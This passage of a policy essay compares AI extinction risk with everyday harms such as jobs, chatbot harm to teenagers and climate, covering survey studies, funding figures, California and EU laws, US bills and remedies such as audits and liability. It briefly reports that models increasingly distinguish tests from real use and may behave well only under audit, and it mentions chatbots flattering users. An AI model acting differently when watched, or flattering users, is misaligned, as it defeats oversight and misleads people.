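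One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi asked again in the third and largest experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. Based on their reported significance level, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

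In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but expected both to have about the same impact. The similar impact ratings are surprising, because existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything very bad. If so, the ratings are a poor guide to which harms they would prioritize.

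The experiments also differ from real life in ways that matter to the critics. Participants read five headlines once and then answered questions, whereas the public has been reading about extinction for more than three years. Participants could also give every danger a high score, but a newspaper has limited space. If it drops an article about families falsely accused of fraud to make room for one about extinction, its readers don't learn about the families, and a survey of their reactions to the extinction article wouldn't show what they missed.

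Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the most careful version of the critics' objection in 2023, said in response to the study that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought campaigners on safety and on everyday harms had often helped each other's causes, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

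### Jobs and children against extinction

A different kind of test makes people choose between messages about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 such messages, three on each of six themes, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in all.

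On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand rules against AI's risks, including extinction. They therefore had no obvious reason to make extinction look like a weak message, though they did have a reason to look for a stronger one. The bigger problem is that three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist who made a user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, and better messages about extinction might have raised the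 average for that theme.

Internet search data fit the result. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The deaths of teenagers seem to have raised more interest in regulation than two years of warnings about human extinction.

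Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for rules on AI in general. If people who fear extinction follow this advice, everyday harms will get more attention. Critics might still object if the resulting laws did little for workers or children.

### Extinction in the news, jobs on people's minds

The autumn of 2026 was a much larger test of whether concern about catastrophe crowds out everyday harms. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus, who thinks this claim is absurd, called him "the media darling of the moment". Within days, the heads of three AI companies called for a slowdown.

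Fear of extinction from AI has grown since 2023, but only among some Americans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. The rise happened over three years, so September's warnings can't explain all of it.

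Concern about catastrophe did not displace worry about everyday harms. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. According to Gallup, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026, and from 62 to 75 per cent among people aged 18 to 29. In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, conducted after the warnings, respondents on the whole expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs (Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

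By Gage's count, voters in the November midterms still decided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, two months after the warnings.

None of this proves that the warnings drew no attention away from everyday harms. Opposition to data centres was already growing before September, and people might have worried about jobs even more if there had been fewer warnings in the news. No similar country went without the warnings, so there is nothing to compare the United States with. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) interviewed the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who takes extinction seriously but worries about "1,000 other things". He wants governments to encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and people can worry about lost jobs without anyone discussing how to do that.

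The answer also depends on whether we measure attention by share or by amount. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI a week, 10 of them about extinction and the rest about everyday harms. After a dramatic warning, they publish 200 a week, 80 of them about extinction. The share about everyday harms has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent, which a critic would see as distraction, but the number of articles about them has risen by a third, from 90 to 120.

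### Who pays for what

The best count of money for AI safety is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists 13 funders, most of them mainly concerned with catastrophe. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, which counts only strict safety work, implies roughly $217 million for 2025.

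For everyday harms, the largest comparable effort seems to be Humanity AI (2026), through which ten American foundations plan to give 500 million dollars over five years, or 100 million a year. In May 2026 it awarded its first shared grants, worth 8 million dollars, and set aside another 10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The Ford Foundation, another of the ten, lists grants such as 500,000 dollars for TechEquity to hold the technology industry accountable and 3 million for a project on how communities can have a say in AI.

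On these figures, work on catastrophe receives between 2 and 18 times as much funding as work on everyday harms, depending on the year and on what counts as safety. Neither end of that range is a fair comparison, because universities, trade unions, children's charities, environmental groups and government statisticians all work on everyday harms, and most of their spending would not appear in a list of AI grants.

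Some funding fits neither side. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is on Manifund's list with 250 million dollars expected for 2026, but that money is partly for work on AI's effect on young people. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a further 50 million dollars for 163 local non-profits, about 307,000 dollars each. These grants help communities mainly by letting them explore how to use AI, rather than by protecting them from it.

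Even a large funding gap would not show that one cause had taken money from the other. A July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from funders new to the field. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety. If it had given less to AI safety, the money would more likely have gone to another of those causes than to research on chatbots and teenagers. Better evidence of diversion would be a foundation that cut its grants for everyday harms after 2023 and explained that extinction now seemed more important.

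Researchers' time is harder to count because it depends on what they would otherwise have done. When an expert in machine learning takes a safety grant, research on everyday harms loses her work if she would have studied discrimination by hiring software, but not if she would have joined an AI company.

The critics have a stronger point about where future funding may come from. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models nearly $7 billion a year in funding, a little over half from Anthropic's founders and the rest from the OpenAI Foundation. Researchers who depended on fortunes made from AI might hesitate to conclude that the companies should stop, or that their present products do serious harm.

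### Weighing a certain harm against an unlikely disaster

Even if concern about catastrophe has taken little away from work on everyday harms so far, a donor or government still has to choose which to fund. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill 100 million people, which amounts to a million expected deaths. Work that cuts this chance by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent, averts 100,000 expected deaths, while work that cuts it by a thousandth, to 0.999 per cent, averts 1,000.

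Suppose the work costs 2 billion dollars, and that a programme against some everyday harm can prevent one death for every 500,000 dollars, or 4,000 deaths for the same money. Work on the catastrophe would then prevent 25 times as many deaths in expectation if it cut the risk by 1/10, but only a quarter as many if it cut the risk by 1/1,000. The two would be equal if it cut the risk by 1/250.

Nobody knows which side of that line real safety work falls on, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Averaging guesses about its effect doesn't help much. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to cut the risk by a tenth, by a thousandth or not at all would expect it to avert about 33,700 deaths, nearly all of them because of the most optimistic guess. Safety work could also backfire, for example by making models easier to sell and so speeding up the race to build them. If it is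 as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, the expected benefit is zero. The 1 per cent is also a guess. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, each of these benefits is ten times smaller.

Some people prefer a sure benefit to a gamble with the same expected value. In the hopeful case, the work lowers the risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9, so it has only a one in a thousand chance of making any difference. Otherwise, either no catastrophe was coming or the work failed to stop it. A small charity might reasonably want better odds of having helped somebody. A government has less excuse, since it already pays for protection against unlikely events, such as fire engines that most streets will never need. *Nature* took the other side in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that called for "serious discussion about actual risks". But a small chance of a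 disaster can be as real a risk as a large chance of something milder.

People whom AI has already harmed may be owed compensation regardless of how many people a future catastrophe might kill. The Dutch government had wronged the families it falsely accused of fraud, so it owed them repayment even if the same money could have prevented more suffering elsewhere. This is a strong argument for compensating victims, but it doesn't settle how to spend money that nobody is owed. Contrasting present people with future ones is also misleading, because most of those who died in a catastrophe ten years from now would be people alive today, including the teenagers who now confide in chatbots.

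A focus on extinction can seem unfair to poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from the British House of Lords that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers. It also objects that wealthy people in the global North call extinction the most important risk while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere. This is a good reason to give poorer countries more say in which risks come first. But a global catastrophe would also be unfair, because it would kill people in countries that had gained little from AI and had no part in building it.

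Irreversibility seems to favour work on catastrophe only partly, because some everyday harms, such as a teenager's suicide, are also permanent. Extinction is different because nobody would be left to rebuild or learn from the mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of later generations would be a further loss. Those who think it would be will give extinction far more weight than a count of 100 million deaths suggests.

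Most donors need to know only what their next million dollars would achieve, and it may achieve more in the smaller field even if the larger one matters more overall. *AI safety philanthropic capital* presents a model in which, until 2033, the safety field has too few skilled people to absorb all the money on offer. If this is right, extra money for safety may achieve less and less over the next few years, while a long-term study of chatbots and teenagers could start as soon as somebody paid for it.

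## Which harms laws address, and which remedies reach several

Critics such as Hanna and Bender fear that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from the people AI is already hurting. California is one place to check this, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law about AI catastrophes and a law about companion chatbots two weeks apart in the autumn of 2025.

### Two California laws

Newsom signed SB 53, the catastrophe law, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). It applies to developers of frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release each new frontier model. All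 frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's full text of the law, defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model would also have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Everyday harms rarely fit this definition. If chatbots caused 800 suicides a year, each would be a separate incident. A job that nobody advertised doesn't count as damaged property, and a data centre emits carbon dioxide even if its models do none of the things the law lists.

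SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to deal with such risks. The OpenAI staff who objected to the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably not have qualified. One provision, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, bears on concentrated power because the cluster would give more people access to computing power. The plan takes effect only if the state funds it.

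SB 243, the chatbot law, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, but only if they know the user is a minor.

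The penalties differ too. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. Under SB 243, any injured person can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If one violation injured 100,000 teenagers, the company could owe at least $100 million.

SB 53 and SB 243 both lost a requirement for outside audits before they became law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of SB 53 that would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that SB 243 once required regular audits. That version would also have made companies count how often a chatbot brought up suicide, a figure researchers need. The final law requires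 them to count only referrals to crisis services, starting in July 2027. A rise in that number could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has made its filter more cautious.

A year later California added more protection for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new measures limit chatbot sessions. They also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

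### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both kinds of rule. It covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps officials decide who receives benefits, so a system like the one that harmed the Dutch families would need risk management and human oversight. It also covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

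These duties start at different times. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal would therefore postpone protection against everyday harms while leaving the rules for the most powerful models in force. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This is plausible, because the rules for high-risk uses affect thousands of organisations and the systemic-risk rules only a few.

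In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Its remit therefore still covered some everyday harms, but not discrimination by algorithms.

### Washington and the states

In the United States, the main legislative dispute is over pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to draft a national AI policy that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety (EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025)).

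In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. The draft's table of contents, in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), lists independent audits and whistleblower protection alongside the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models.

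After seven weeks of consultation, Obernolte and Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas of catastrophic risk it covers, but states could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for renewable periods of up to 90 days if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

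Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, supported the new bill because of this change (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*). Trahan's office has an interest in publicising praise for her bill, but the group's change of position is still significant. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, also welcomed the narrower pre-emption and "strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases.

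Senators were meanwhile negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would place AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It too would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By then members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it with Democrats in control of both houses.

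### Has one kind of law cost the other?

California's record suggests that legislatures can address both AI catastrophes and chatbot harms. In one session, its Democratic-led legislature passed SB 53 on catastrophes and SB 243 on chatbots, among more than a dozen AI laws that autumn (Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025)). Democrats sponsored both bills, and the state senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)). Nobody can know whether SB 243 would have kept its audits if legislators had spent no time on catastrophes. But SB 53 lost its audits too, so legislators evidently didn't weaken the chatbot bill to strengthen the catastrophe bill.

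Expert bodies narrowed their scope most clearly. The British institute dropped bias, and the second *International AI Safety Report* left out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to focus on risks from the most capable systems and to complement other assessments, such as one by a United Nations panel. That division of labour may be sensible, but only if the other body covers the omitted subjects and governments read both reports. An institute with a fixed staff has to choose its subjects more narrowly than a legislature that can pass a dozen laws.

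Pre-emption could in future trade protection from AI's current harms for protection from a disaster. This would happen if Congress offered strong rules on catastrophic risk in return for abolishing state laws on chatbots or hiring software. The FRONTIER Act avoids this trade by overriding state rules only where it supplies national ones. The executive order protects child safety but not other everyday concerns, so a state law against discriminatory hiring software would be more exposed than SB 243.

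### Seven remedies and six kinds of harm

If AI's harms had one cause that governments could weaken, we might expect one remedy to reduce them all. The table compares seven candidates. Liability here means paying damages after harm occurs, while a duty of care lets a regulator intervene beforehand. The entries are judgements, and most rest on argument because few governments have tried these remedies on AI.

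| Remedy | Jobs | Children's mental health | Disinformation | Concentrated power | Climate | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Little or nothing | Helps | Helps a little | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Helps a little |
| Duty of care | Little or nothing | Helps | Helps a little | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Helps |
| Independent audits | Little or nothing | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
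| Competition law | Helps or hurts | Helps or hurts | Helps a little | Helps | Little or nothing | May hurt |
| Carbon pricing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Helps | Little or nothing |
| Tax on automation | Helps or hurts | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Helps a little | Helps a little | Little or nothing |
| Limits on computing power | Helps or hurts | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Helps or hurts | Helps | Helps |

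Liability can help chatbot users and politicians whom fake videos depict, but not graduates who missed out on jobs that nobody advertised, because a court has to identify the victim and trace the damage. Liability also deters less as the possible damage grows beyond what a company could pay. At $10 million a life, damages for 100 million deaths would come to $1,000 trillion. Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, $1.75 trillion, would cover less than 0.2 per cent of that.

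Audits apply to more of these harms than any other remedy because missing information contributes to several of them. An outside tester could check a chatbot for flattery or secret loyalty to an executive, or verify a company's electricity figures. But an audit helps only if somebody acts on the result, and an auditor who depends on the company for work may hesitate to fail it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well only during an audit.

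Carbon pricing, by contrast, is a strong remedy for one harm, climate change. A price of $200 a tonne would add about 7 cents to a kilowatt-hour at the carbon intensity of Google's grids. That would push developers towards cleaner electricity, but it would raise the cost of a thousand typical Gemini prompts by less than 2 cents, which is too little to make teenagers use chatbots less.

A tax on automation could in principle stop wasteful automation and permit the useful kind, but it would be hard to set correctly. In the earlier example, a company gains $5 an hour by replacing a worker who then loses $20. A tax of $20 an hour would stop the purchase, which would have made society $15 an hour worse off. If the machine produced an extra $20 of value an hour, the company would gain $25, so it would pay the tax and still buy the machine, leaving society $5 an hour better off. The government could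 give the proceeds to the worker. In practice, no tax office knows what each worker could earn elsewhere, and a tax set too high would block useful machines, while one set too low would change nothing. Software also makes it hard to tell which hours of work a machine has replaced, especially if the company never hired anyone to do the work.

Limits on computing power could slow the development of the most dangerous models. They would do little about persuasion or dependence, since a model small enough to run on a laptop can already persuade people about as well as a version of GPT-4o. The effect on emissions depends on what the limit covers. A limit on each training run would not restrict how many data centres companies build to answer users' questions, whereas a limit on total computing power would also cap much of the demand for electricity.

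None of the seven remedies clearly helps with jobs, so none clearly helps with all six harms. The harms may still share a cause, but this makes it less likely that treating one cause would spare governments from having to choose. Liability and a duty of care, which change a company's incentives most directly, do most for children and for catastrophic risk. This fits the earlier evidence on commercial pressure, which was strongest for chatbots.

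### When one remedy undoes another

Breaking up the largest AI companies would reduce their market power and political influence. But in Gan's model of the race to build advanced AI, extra competitors make every laboratory go faster. A government worried about both monopoly and catastrophe might therefore want to impose binding safety rules before breaking up any company, so that the new companies would compete on price and quality rather than by skipping safety tests.

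Strict licensing has the opposite drawback of favouring large companies. Suppose a licence costs $50 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $100 million. The large company might even welcome the rule, and it would have the most money to spend on influencing the licensing office.

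SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act deal with this by giving large developers more duties than small ones. But a small developer may still build something dangerous. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need further legislation. A threshold based on what a model can do would address this risk better than one based on revenue, but a company might not know whether its model met the threshold until it had finished training.

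Competition law can also hinder caution. If three leading laboratories agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and a regulator might treat the agreement as a cartel. A legislature could exempt such agreements, but it would have to stop companies from using the exemption to fix prices.

### The "AI Roadmap" and the case for liability

The Center for Humane Technology blames much of AI's harm on a race to dominate the market, but its "AI Roadmap" proposes seven principles rather than a single cure. Under these principles, AI companies should build AI safely and openly, owe the public a duty of care, and design products around human well-being. AI should not automate away meaningful work or come at the expense of people's rights. Countries should agree on limits for AI, and power over it should be balanced in society.

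The Center's principles cover four of the five everyday harms fairly directly, but none is about the climate. They could also conflict with each other, as licensing and competition can, because international limits on AI need an authority strong enough to enforce them, and that authority would itself hold a great deal of power. The goals for work are the hardest to turn into law. The Center wants companies to reinvest their gains in education and retraining, but a company racing its rivals has little reason to do that unless a tax or a contract makes it.

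The Center for Humane Technology details its liability proposal in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, which would treat the riskiest AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. For those systems, this would settle the question now before the California courts in the cases against OpenAI. A victim would have to prove that a system's design or warnings were unreasonably unsafe and had caused the harm.

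The test for a design compares the likelihood and seriousness of harm with the burden of preventing it, including any loss of usefulness. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and a flaw that does $10 million of harm to one user in 100,000. The expected harm is $100 million. If a safer design would cost $50 million in engineering and lost usefulness, the existing design is unreasonably unsafe. If the flaw harmed only one user in a million, the expected harm would be $10 million and the existing design would pass.

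Developers would also publish a data sheet, modelled on those for hazardous chemicals, listing the system's intended uses, training data, known risks and test results. A developer that met these requirements would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though a victim could try to prove otherwise.

That presumption creates an incentive, but it also weakens the proposal. OpenAI might have qualified for it with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and an injured user would then have had to show what the company's tests had missed. The framework acknowledges in an endnote that foreseeability may be difficult to prove, since the technology changes quickly and its output is hard to predict. It suggests letting a federal agency define what developers should foresee.

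The definition of the riskiest systems also needs work. It is partly based on a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and its list of high-risk uses includes elections and vehicles but not companionship, so it might not cover a companion chatbot built on a small model. Even a perfect definition would deter only companies that expected victims to sue and win often enough to make carelessness unprofitable.

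### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from damage, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The three are founding a research organisation called STABL.

They expect AI to transform society and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making one company's model safe, or keeping it out of the wrong hands, will not be enough, because somebody else will have a similar one. They also think that how fast AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves, which leaves time to reform institutions. They criticise both people who rely only on slowing AI down and people who defend every existing institution. Clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, so they ask how to make trials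 faster without making them less safe.

Manual backups for AI systems could make critical infrastructure more resilient. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to America's essential services faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If a hospital's AI scheduling system failed once every five years and took ten days to repair, at a loss of $10 million a day, the loss would average $20 million a year. A manual backup that cost $5 million a year and limited each disruption to one day would reduce the annual total, including the backup, to $7 million. The backup would be worth having whether the failure came from a hacker, a faulty model or a power cut.

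Resilience's main advantage over the other remedies is that it works without proof of who or what caused the harm. Unemployment insurance helps a young graduate whether AI or high interest rates cost her the job, and a quick, fair appeal would have helped the Dutch families whatever software the tax authority used. This advantage matters most in the jobs column of the table, where the other remedies do worst.

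Critics dispute how much time institutions have to adapt to AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that superintelligent AI could differ so much from these that work on governance and on controlling AI is urgent. Kapoor and colleagues respond partly by citing their first tests, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. These results could soon be out of date because the technology is changing fast, so they plan to repeat the tests regularly. If agents soon do open-ended research well, institutions may have far less time to adapt than *AI as Normal Technology* assumes.

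In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, a short response by a consultant, Neely (2026) grants that organisations which redesign themselves quickly can break controls they later miss, but adds that waiting isn't neutral, because the tools arrive anyway. A hurried reform could, for example, use AI to speed up a tax office's decisions by abolishing appeals, which would leave people unable to challenge mistakes.

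Resilience may also be less neglected than its supporters think. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI" and that British searches for "AI resilience" have risen 4,500 per cent in a year. But popularity doesn't mean that anyone has built the backups, and the term is so broad that almost any project can claim the money.

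Resilience cannot replace prevention. Extinction and a child's death are irreversible, and sea walls do not remove carbon dioxide from the air. Resilience also shifts costs to the public if taxpayers fund retraining, backup systems and fraud prevention while AI companies keep the profits. A levy on the companies could pay for these defences, but it would give them no reason to do less damage if careful and careless companies paid the same.
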